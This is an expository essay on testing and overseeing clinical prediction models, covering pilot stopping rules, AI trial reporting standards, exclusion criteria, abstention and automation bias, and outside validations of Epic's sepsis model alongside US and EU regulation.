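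This rule would give a small subgroup almost no protection. The model in the earlier example detects 95% of ill patients, except in a group making up 2% of them, where it detects half. That model would trigger a pause 3% of the time, compared with 2% for a model without the fault. A pilot therefore also needs a rule for single events. For example, the hospital could pause the pilot and investigate after even one outcome that its auditors had said should never happen.

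Both rules depend on the hospital finding out about the misses. Suppose the model misses 30% of ill patients, but only half of those it misses come back to the same hospital, so the hospital never learns that the others were ill. Among the patients the hospital knows were ill, the model appears to miss about 18%, and the chance of a pause drops from 89% to 48%.

### Randomised trials and their reporting standards

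A pilot has too few patients to show whether a model improves their health, and it usually has no comparison group. A randomised trial has enough patients and a comparison group. Park and colleagues insist that the trial should compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't, rather than the model alone with doctors alone, because most medical models are meant to assist someone.

A stepped-wedge trial introduces the model gradually. All the hospitals start without it, then adopt it at different times until every one is using it. Meanwhile, researchers can compare hospitals that have the model with those still waiting, and a serious problem at the first few hospitals can halt the rollout to the rest. The design takes more resources because every hospital has to install the model.

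Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024), found 86 trials, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive main result. Researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing trials, so the share among all trials could be lower. A trial can also have a positive main result even if a minority of patients were harmed, and readers can learn of that harm only if the researchers looked for it and reported what they found.

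*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, a reporting standard for the plan that researchers write before a trial. Researchers following the ordinary SPIRIT checklist already describe how they will collect adverse events, both those they ask about and those that participants report unprompted. They also describe any stopping guidelines and say who will see the interim results and make the final decision to stop. Under SPIRIT-AI, they must also describe any plans to identify and analyse the model's errors, or justify having none.

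CONSORT-AI, from *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), covers the published results. Under it, researchers should report the findings of any error analysis and how they identified the errors. The reason given in both standards is that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee and could be catastrophic if many hospitals used the system. Under both, researchers should also state which version of the model the trial used.

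DECIDE-AI is for the early live studies that come before a large trial. Its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025), has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Khan and Seto explain that researchers following DECIDE-AI should provide a method of identifying errors and discuss safety, and that it also covers human factors, meaning how people interact with the system.

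These standards make it harder to omit errors from a report without readers noticing, but they set no minimum for how thoroughly investigators must search for errors. CONSORT-AI lets investigators define what counts as a performance error, and a trial can comply by explaining why it analysed none. A team that defines an error as a disagreement with the recorded outcome would not count the asthma prediction as one, which is a good reason to log adverse events separately from errors.

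### Where models differ from drugs

In a drug trial, researchers can start with a small dose and increase it. A model has no dose, but a hospital can increase its influence in stages. The hospital can start by showing the output only after the doctor has decided, then show it beforehand, and let the model act alone only much later, if ever. Park and colleagues instead treat the choice of threshold as the equivalent of dose, but this is a weak parallel, because changing the threshold to reduce false alarms also increases the number of missed patients.

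Passing a trial at one hospital is weaker evidence for the next hospital when the trial tests a model rather than a drug. A drug contains the same molecule everywhere, though patients' bodies differ, while a model can receive quite different data at each hospital, as the file formats in Toronto show. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating models locally in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. This is more practical than repeating a drug trial, because a silent trial needs only a data connection and a way to check outcomes. A small hospital may still wait years to see 138 ill patients, but running the model silently for a few weeks would be enough to expose a fault as large as Toronto's.

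Developers also update models, whereas changing a drug's molecule makes it a new drug. Saini and colleagues propose sending each major update back to an appropriate earlier stage and setting rules in advance for returning to the old version if the new one does worse. US regulators let manufacturers specify certain changes beforehand, along with the methods for testing them. Systems that keep learning while in use are harder to fit into staged testing. Park and colleagues concede that these might need several phases of evaluation at once, and SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI excluded them because there were no real examples in healthcare in 2020. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) advises against letting a medical model retrain itself without human oversight.

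An updated model, unlike a reformulated drug, can be tested on past patients. A hospital that has kept the data from its silent trial can run the new version on the same cases in an afternoon, provided the developers did not use those cases to make the update. Doctors do not see the predictions in this test, so it cannot show how they will respond to the new version.

The most serious difference between models and drugs is that a model's harms can go unnoticed. A patient who gets a rash from a new drug will probably mention it, but a patient whose illness the model missed goes home reassured. If they get worse, they may go to another hospital or blame bad luck. Neither the patient nor the doctor has any reason to report the model.

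The remedy is to scan some of the patients whom the model classified as healthy. In the invented test set of 1,000 patients, the model recommended no scan for 800, and 14 of those were ill. If the hospital scanned a random 200 of the 800, it would expect to find three or four of the 14. That is too few for a precise estimate, but if missed patients rose from 14 to 50, the same check would find about 12, and the hospital would know something had gone wrong. The check would mean nearly 200 unnecessary scans, which is easier to justify for an ultrasound than for a test that involves radiation.

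## Deciding on whom the model is not to be used

Scanning some of the patients whom the model classified as healthy reveals an illness only after the model has missed it. A hospital can also decide beforehand which patients the model should not assess. Clinical trials similarly use exclusion criteria, which are stated conditions that keep a person out of the trial.

Researchers exclude some people because the treatment is more dangerous for them. For example, a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys can build up to a toxic level in someone with kidney failure. Researchers also exclude people whose results would be hard to interpret, such as patients who already take a similar drug, and people who cannot give consent.

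Danger is the reason that applies most directly to models, because a model may make most of its errors on patients who differ from those in its training data. Unclear results matter mainly in a pilot, where the organisers might leave out patients whose outcomes the hospital will never learn. Consent matters if the pilot counts as research.

A developer states a model's exclusion criteria as part of its intended use. Liu and colleagues quote FDA guidance that manufacturers should describe the disease and the patients a device is for, including any differences related to sex or ethnicity. The developer can also limit the model to a setting, such as inpatient hospital care, and state whether a doctor must oversee the output.

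*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) gives the example of a breast cancer model from the University of Cambridge that predicts how patients will fare under different treatments. The developers used data on almost a million women. Only one man gets breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and hormonal differences make it hard to apply what is known about women to men. The developers therefore left men out of both the training data and the intended use.

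### Named groups, input checks and abstention

The rule against using the breast cancer model on men is a named exclusion. This kind of exclusion works only if someone thinks of the group and the hospital can tell who belongs to it.

An input check examines the data before the model runs. It can be as simple as rejecting blurred X-rays or files of the wrong type. A check on file types would have stopped the Toronto kidney model from reading the PNG images it failed on.

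A more general input check measures how far a new case lies from the training data. One common measure is

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where $x$ is the list of the patient's features, $\mu$ contains the training averages, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary, separately and together. Plenty of adults are 190 cm tall and plenty weigh 50 kg, but someone who is both is unusual, and $d$ is large for that person. If $d$ exceeds a set limit, the case goes to a doctor.

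With abstention, the model withholds its prediction when its own output indicates uncertainty, and a person decides instead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the terms "novelty rejection" for turning away cases unlike the training data and "ambiguity rejection" for turning away cases close to the model's decision boundary. A case can be ambiguous without being novel. For example, if a quarter of the patients with a very common set of symptoms are ill, the training data will contain many such patients, but the model still cannot distinguish the ill ones from the rest.

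### When to pass a case to a person

Let $g(x) = 1$ if the model handles case $x$, and $g(x) = 0$ if it passes the case on. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles, and the selective error rate is its error rate on those cases:

$$\phi = P(g(X)=1), \qquad R = P(\hat{y} \ne Y \mid g(X)=1)$$

Lower coverage usually means a lower error rate, because the model abstains on its most doubtful cases first. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) credits Chow (1970) and later research on selective prediction with formalising this trade-off.

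To decide which cases to pass on, a hospital can compare costs. Suppose a patient has an estimated risk $p$, a missed illness costs $c_m$, a false alarm costs $c_f$, and a doctor's review costs $r$. Not scanning the patient has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$, and scanning has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$. The model would choose the cheaper of the two, so the hospital should pass the case on when

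$$\min\{\,p\,c_m,\; (1-p)\,c_f\,\} > r$$

The invented test set of 1,000 patients can serve as an example. Let a missed illness cost 40, a false alarm 10 and a review 4. (These costs are also invented, but they fit the 20% threshold used earlier, since at that risk scanning and not scanning are equally costly.)

| Estimated risk | Patients | Expected cost without review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
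| 70% | 80 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | Scan |
| 25% | 120 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | Pass to a doctor |
| 4% | 200 | 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 | No scan |
| 1% | 600 | 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 | No scan |

Coverage is 88%. The error rate drops from 12.8% to 4.3%, and the total cost from 1,700 to 1,280. But the model still misses the same 14 ill patients, because their risk estimates were all low. The improvement comes entirely from avoiding 90 false alarms among the patients it passed on. If a missed illness cost 200, the hospital would also pass on the 200 patients with a 4% risk. Coverage would then be 68%, and the model would miss six ill patients.

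A hospital that does not want to put a number on the harm of a missed illness can instead set a minimum coverage and choose the rule with the lowest error rate at that coverage. This suits a hospital that knows how many cases its doctors have time to review.

### How doctors handle the cases they are passed

The review cost $r$ includes the doctor's mistakes as well as the doctor's time. Developers often estimate those mistakes from doctors working without a model, assuming that a doctor who receives a case from the model will decide as if the model did not exist.

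Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without a model's predictions. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the rest, the researchers withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect, and showed a message saying that the model was leaving the decision to the clinician. The results below cover only the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or was one of those few correct ones.

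| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise from 31% to 42%. But it cannot explain why clinicians missed at least as many treatments when wrong predictions were withheld as when they were shown, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those two groups at random.

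These error rates are for difficult cases in an online survey, but they show how much the assumption can matter. Among patients with a 25% risk in the invented example, doctors' mistakes would cost 6.1 per patient at the error rates in the first row and 7.3 at those in the last. The doctor's time adds 1, so a review would cost 7.1 or 8.3. The model's own decision costs 7.5, so passing these patients on is worthwhile only if doctors ignore the model's abstention.

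The system in the survey was also unrealistically good at choosing which predictions to withhold, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to find the wrong ones. A real model has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates.

### Confident mistakes

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied what happens when that uncertainty is misleading. They measured a model's confidence as

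$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model gives to the answer it considers more likely. Confidence is zero at 50% and about 1.5 at 95%. Since it depends only on the model's estimate, anything that distorts the estimate distorts the confidence as well. A model that has learned to detect chest tubes instead of the fluid around the lungs can confidently classify a patient with fluid and no tube as healthy. An abstention rule would let that prediction through.

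The researchers tested abstention on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays, in which models were known to rely on misleading associations. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group did not reliably rise. It fell when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, and on the X-rays it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap widened.

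Jones and colleagues also proved that if a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve, abstention raises the group's accuracy when the model is right more than half the time, and lowers it otherwise. A prediction's margin is its confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. For example, if an invented group's margins follow such a curve with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right for 40% of the group. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it is right for only 32% of those it still handles.

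Training the models to perform similarly across groups largely solved the problem, but this requires group labels in the training data, so it would not help a hidden subgroup.

Later papers describe a different way for abstention to widen gaps. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models are often more uncertain about under-represented groups, whose members then receive unaided decisions more often than others. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* finds the same problem in small subgroups and proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions, which avoids penalising a group merely for being small. However, the paper also cites a 2021 result in favour of abstention. Schreuder and Chzhen showed that a model forced to decide every case cannot always meet certain standards of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups.

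### Which exclusions would have protected the asthmatics

In the invented pneumonia example, the model estimated a 5% risk of death for the 1,000 patients with asthma and 10% for the other 9,000, and the hospital sent home anyone below 8%. Suppose the hospital now refers everyone with an estimate between 6% and 12% to a doctor, because those are the close calls. Doctors would then see all 9,000 patients without asthma, but the hospital would still send home the patients with asthma, who are in the most danger.

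A more elaborate measure of uncertainty would not help. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including ensembles, in which developers train multiple models and can treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble can expose underspecification, but all its models would learn the asthma pattern, so their predictions would agree.

An input check would not help either, because one training patient in ten had asthma and nothing was wrong with their records.

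Excluding patients with asthma by name would work, because doctors would continue to send them to intensive care. The exclusion would do almost no harm, since these patients were already getting good treatment. But the researchers in the 1990s could have written this exclusion only because a rule-learning method had found the asthma pattern. They would not have listed chronic lung disease or chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues flagged two decades later.

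### Admitting only groups with evidence

A hospital can instead exclude everyone by default and use the model only on groups for which tests have shown that it performs well enough. Nobody then has to guess what might go wrong. The researchers who worried about pregnant women with pneumonia would not have needed to find a misleading pattern, because the hospital would have excluded pregnant women until someone had tested the model on them.

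Exclusion by default protects people who are rare in the data almost automatically, but it protects a well-represented group from a confounder only if the hospital asks for the right evidence before using the model on that group. The pneumonia model was well calibrated for asthmatics on past records, so a hospital that accepted calibration as sufficient evidence would have used the model on them and sent them home. To catch this error, the hospital would have had to ask for evidence about patients treated the way the model's output suggests.

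It also leaves out a lot of people. Suppose the hospital wants to know the model's sensitivity in each group to within five percentage points, which takes about 138 ill patients if the sensitivity is around 90%. A test set with 500 ill patients can then admit only groups that make up at least 28% of the ill. Now suppose there are 20 unrelated conditions, each affecting 5% of patients. None of them has enough ill patients in the test set, and the share of patients with at least one of them is

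$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the hospital excluded anyone with an untested condition, it could use the model on only about a third of its patients. In practice it would have to decide which conditions are likely to matter, and that brings back some of the guesswork.

Exclusion by default would have made a clear difference for DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions that Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss. Google released it in 2021 to people of all skin tones in Europe. Only 46 of the 16,530 cases used to train the underlying model, and one of the 4,146 used to validate it, came from people with the darkest of six skin types. The model covered 26 conditions, so for many of them there was no such case. Google said it gathered more data before the release, but there are no public figures on how the app performed in use.

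Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that when a model would help one group and harm another, developers should release it only for the group it helps. Releasing it to everyone would harm the second group, and withholding it from everyone would deny the first group treatment benefits without helping the second. If the model mostly gives the second group false alarms that lead them to a specialist sooner, it may still do them more good than harm. Vandersluis and Savulescu would then release it to everyone and publish separate error rates for each group.

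Vandersluis and Savulescu's argument assumes that care for the excluded group stays as it was. A clinic that cut its dermatologists' hours because the app handled most patients would make the excluded patients worse off. They themselves raise another problem, that a company allowed to sell a version for the majority has less reason to build one for everybody else. They want regulators to require a scientific reason for each exclusion and a plan to end it, but they accept that some groups may be too small for a model ever to serve them safely.

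### Women in early drug trials

The history of women in American drug trials shows how hard it can be to end an exclusion. In 1977, the FDA recommended keeping women who could become pregnant out of phase I and early phase II trials. They could join once researchers had tested the drug for reproductive harm and had some evidence that it worked.

FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development* explains the recommendation that early drug trials exclude premenopausal women capable of becoming pregnant, unless they had life-threatening diseases. Exposure to thalidomide and DES in the womb had caused birth defects, and early trials often began before researchers had finished testing whether a drug could harm a fetus. These trials also offered participants no clear medical benefit to weigh against that risk.

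As written, this exclusion was narrow and temporary. But women's health groups argued that it discouraged researchers from including women in later trials, and others were concerned that it affected even women with life-threatening diseases. Investigators were also cautious because they feared legal liability, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication.

Whether drug trials included enough women is disputed. According to the FDA's summary, a 1992 report from the US Congress's audit office concluded that they had not, given how many women had the diseases in question. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, later told a workshop that women's share of participants had generally matched how common the disease was among them. But he agreed with the auditors that FDA trial data had not been routinely analyzed by sex. So doctors learned less than they could have from the women who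 took part about how the drugs worked in women.

The FDA lifted the restriction in July 1993 and said that review boards, investigators and patients should have more say in whether women take part (FDA, 1993). However, Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* reports that a review of some 4,000 later trials found that about a quarter still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant.

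An exclusion criterion for a model could outlast its purpose in the same way, so it should come with a review date and a plan for collecting the missing data. Hospitals have an advantage over drug researchers, who cannot test a drug on pregnant women without exposing them to it. A hospital can run a model silently on the patients it excludes and compare the predictions with what happens to them. This would show whether the model predicts accurately for a group that was rare in its training data, but it would not reveal an error like the asthma one.

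### Keeping excluded patients away from the model

An exclusion criterion on a label does not protect patients if doctors forget it. Software that blocks the model whenever a patient's list of past diagnoses includes asthma is more reliable, but it fails if the list is incomplete. Suppose asthma is missing from the lists of 100 of the 1,000 hypothetical asthmatics but is recorded on the admission forms that the model uses. The software would not block the model for these patients, and the model would send them home. About 20 of them would die instead of five.

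It is unclear how often hospitals use models on patients outside the stated population. The Mississauga hospitals considered looking for any abnormality with a model built for ten kinds of chest problem, so a buyer's purpose can differ from the developer's. Unless a regulator enforces the label, the hospital has to notice the difference itself.

Input checks do not rely on anyone's memory, but they have other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues note that medical data are so complex that unfamiliar cases can be hard to define. Goetz and colleagues warn that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it is meant to protect. For example, a detector that uses the network's own intermediate values may fail to flag images from an unusual scanner, because the network has learned to ignore such differences.

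A detector also raises false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary cases. It flags about 59 cases, of which about 50 are ordinary. If five out of six warnings are false, staff may start to ignore them.

Goetz and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such methods alone when the risk is medium or high, and want a person involved whenever the outcome directly affects a patient. Vandersluis, one of those coauthors, and Savulescu go further. If there is no workable way to avoid using a model on a vulnerable group, they would delay its release for everyone until it works reasonably well for that group.

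## Independent review before release

Delaying a release costs a developer money, so the developer is badly placed to judge when patients need a delay. In clinical research, outsiders have the final say on such decisions, and the people running a trial have to convince them.

### Who reviews a clinical trial

An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) reviews a study's plan before anyone takes part. It weighs the risks, checks what participants will be told about them, and can refuse to let the study begin. The committee cannot judge the study's results because it does this review before there are any.

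A data safety monitoring board works while a clinical trial is running. In many trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the new treatment. The board can find out, so it can compare deaths in the two groups and advise the sponsor to stop the trial. A regulator such as the FDA judges the finished product from the developer's application and can keep it off the market.

| Reviewer | What it sees | What it can do | Counterpart for a predictive model |
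|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | The plan | Refuse permission to start | The same committee, if the test counts as research |
| Monitoring board | Results by treatment group, during the trial | Advise stopping | The same kind of board in a randomised trial, often none in a pilot or in ordinary use |
| Regulator | The developer's application | Refuse approval | The same regulator, if the law counts the model as a medical device |

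A hospital can start using a predictive model that no ethics committee, monitoring board or regulator has reviewed. Buying a model and switching it on doesn't usually count as research, so the hospital doesn't need an ethics committee's permission. Without a trial there is no monitoring board, and some software is exempt from the regulator's review.

*Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes South Korean government guidelines from August 2023 that adapt the phases of a clinical trial into six stages for medical AI and try to assign a reviewer to each. A data review board checks the dataset, an ethics committee reviews the plan for the model, and the government becomes involved when the model goes into use. But for the stage in which developers train and validate the model, the guidelines list only the researchers,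 the developers and their own institutions as reviewers. A shortcut or a subgroup failure would be easiest to catch at this stage. Kim and colleagues, who helped write the guidelines, consider the reliance on self-regulation a weakness and say the scheme is untested in practice.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical records software from Epic Systems, which built a model into the software to warn doctors of sepsis. The model, a form of logistic regression, gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters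 at three health systems and told customers that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* recounts how one of them came to check it. The University of Michigan's health system asked Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher there, to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning. Singh noticed that vendors disclosed little about their products. His own hospital had a licence for the sepsis model, and nobody had independently validated it.

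Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published their results in 2021. They had examined 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation says that doctors would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one case, but the counts in the same article imply about eight, which is also the figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.)

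The model looks worse when compared with doctors than it does by its AUC. Of the patients it missed, 60% got antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, and whom it could therefore have helped, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. About 680 others got late treatment and no alert, so the model found about a fifth of the patients whom doctors treated late.

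Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its use with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Deaths are a more important measure than AUC, but without a randomised comparison the reduction could have had other causes. Epic also objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which leads to more false alarms. Michigan used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases than the 67% missed at 6.

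### A model that followed the doctors

According to the University of Michigan, Singh attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to the teams' different definitions of sepsis, not to an error in Epic's analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had defined its onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

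The definition caused a serious problem because antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the patient's score, and the patient later counts as a correct prediction. The doctor's suspicion, which the records do not contain, therefore acts as a hidden confounder. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

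In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, changing only which predictions counted, to measure the effect of that choice.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
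| Until the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test were treated as signs that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Only 5% of the alerts that came before any such order were correct. Since 4.9% of all the patients developed sepsis, doctors learned almost nothing from these alerts.

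The 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours of arriving, so they had little time to reach a high score, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. Still, these results show little sign of the early warning the model was supposed to give.

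### Twenty-two studies of Epic's tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 independent studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The abstract gives the number of sites as 34, but the results section gives it as 40. The review averaged the AUCs for each model with at least two studies.

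| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Average in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's performance figure for predicting deterioration held up well, and its figure for returning patients nearly did. Developers' figures are therefore not always inflated, but a hospital cannot tell from them which to trust. Patel and colleagues note that Epic's performance documents require institutional access, so outsiders have trouble even seeing the figures.

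The 0.65 average for sepsis is based on less evidence than it appears to be, because only three of the 22 studies contributed to it. Two are the Michigan studies already described, which cover overlapping periods at the same hospital and so probably count many patients twice. The third covers nine hospitals in one network, so the average in effect describes two health systems.

The range across the nine hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72, is more useful to a buyer. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals with many patients at risk of sepsis, which had the most reason to want the model, could therefore expect it to perform worst.

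In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models, that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems.

### Checking the second version

Epic is right that the three sepsis studies tested the old version. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, whose 2026 paper is the validation Epic cites.

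Epic's new version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and each hospital can refit it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Atlanta and Cleveland and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with what Epic had told them. Singh and several other researchers who had criticised the first version took part, so it is hard to accuse the study of favouring Epic.

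The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure, but the improvement is smaller than a jump from 0.63 to 0.92 suggests. On the new study's patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who soon went home. Such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis, and at the two health systems with the highest AUCs, half of all encounters lasted no more than about five hours.

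Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The thresholds ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 in Atlanta, and between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

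The alerts may also have affected the results, because doctors were already seeing them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version went live, so the effect was probably not large. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study was also not designed to show whether the model saved lives.

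Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran the new version silently before considering it for use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart. The new version's performance also depended less on doctors already suspecting sepsis than the old version's had. Under the same definition, leaving out predictions made after an order for antibiotics or cultures did not lower the AUC, but leaving out those made after a lactate test lowered it to 0.75.

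The outside criticism seems to have done some good, because Epic changed what the critics had complained about. But outside review came late for both versions. The first had been on sale for about three years when the Michigan study appeared. The second was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, six months before Wong and colleagues published the first large validation at several health systems.

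### What American and European law requires

The Michigan researchers blamed the spread of such models partly on "loose federal regulations". Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device in the US, so the FDA does not review it. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let a health professional review the basis for its advice instead of relying on it. A program that suggests a drug and cites the guideline would probably qualify, while one that gives an unexplained score is much less likely to. In guidance from 2022, the FDA treated software that raises an alert for sepsis as a device.

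In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices that need review. It proposed recommending that developers report performance by subgroup and explain how they kept the test data independent of the training data. These recommendations may change, and FDA guidance is not binding even when final. Developers can also ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that already need an outside assessment. Developers must examine their data for bias, make human oversight possible, and manage known or reasonably foreseeable risks. The duties take effect in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has to leave unforeseeable risks largely to monitoring after release, because developers cannot manage them in advance.

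Reviewers can also judge only the evidence they receive. The typical study behind the devices the FDA cleared up to 2023 had about 300 patients. If one in ten is ill, the study has 30 ill patients, and a group that makes up a tenth of the ill contributes only three of them, too few to reveal a failure in that group. Most of those studies also used only existing records, like the ones that hid the asthma error. Counting recalls would underestimate what reviewers miss, because manufacturers recall a product only after somebody notices the fault.

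### Hospital committees

Unlike a regulator, a hospital committee like Singh's has access to the hospital's own patients, can ask the doctors what they do with the alerts, and may be able to get the model switched off. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run a model silently before using it and set aside money for local validation and monitoring.

This is a lot to ask of a small hospital. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for fitting the new sepsis model to local patients. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need three and a half years of records for that, and then more patients for the test. It would also need analysts who can choose a definition of sepsis and defend it. Dutta and colleagues' three AUCs came from the same model and patients under different definitions, so a committee that picks its definition after seeing the results can make a model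 look better or worse.

Committees also depend on the vendor. Singh pointed out that Epic both develops models and controls the software through which hospitals run other developers' models, and he thought Epic's own models deserved more scrutiny for that reason. The hospital that employs a committee may also have an interest in the outcome of the review, because US health agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis.

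In 2011, US banking regulators told banks that people who were not involved in developing a model should validate it and should have the authority to challenge its developers. These validators are bank employees, so they are less independent than an outside reviewer. But they can inspect the code and data of models built in-house, and government examiners check their work. A hospital committee reviewing a commercial model often cannot inspect its code or data and has no government examiner checking the review.

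### Whether outside review is worth the delay

If a model works, patients may die while it is under review. The length of the delay depends on how common the illness is. The 2021 study covered stays from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), which works out at about eight cases of sepsis a day. At that rate, the hospital would need six weeks to collect the roughly 340 cases required to estimate a sensitivity of around a third to within five percentage points. That is a short delay for a product that then spreads to hundreds of hospitals. The objection to review is much stronger for a rare disease or a small hospital, because the same test could take years.

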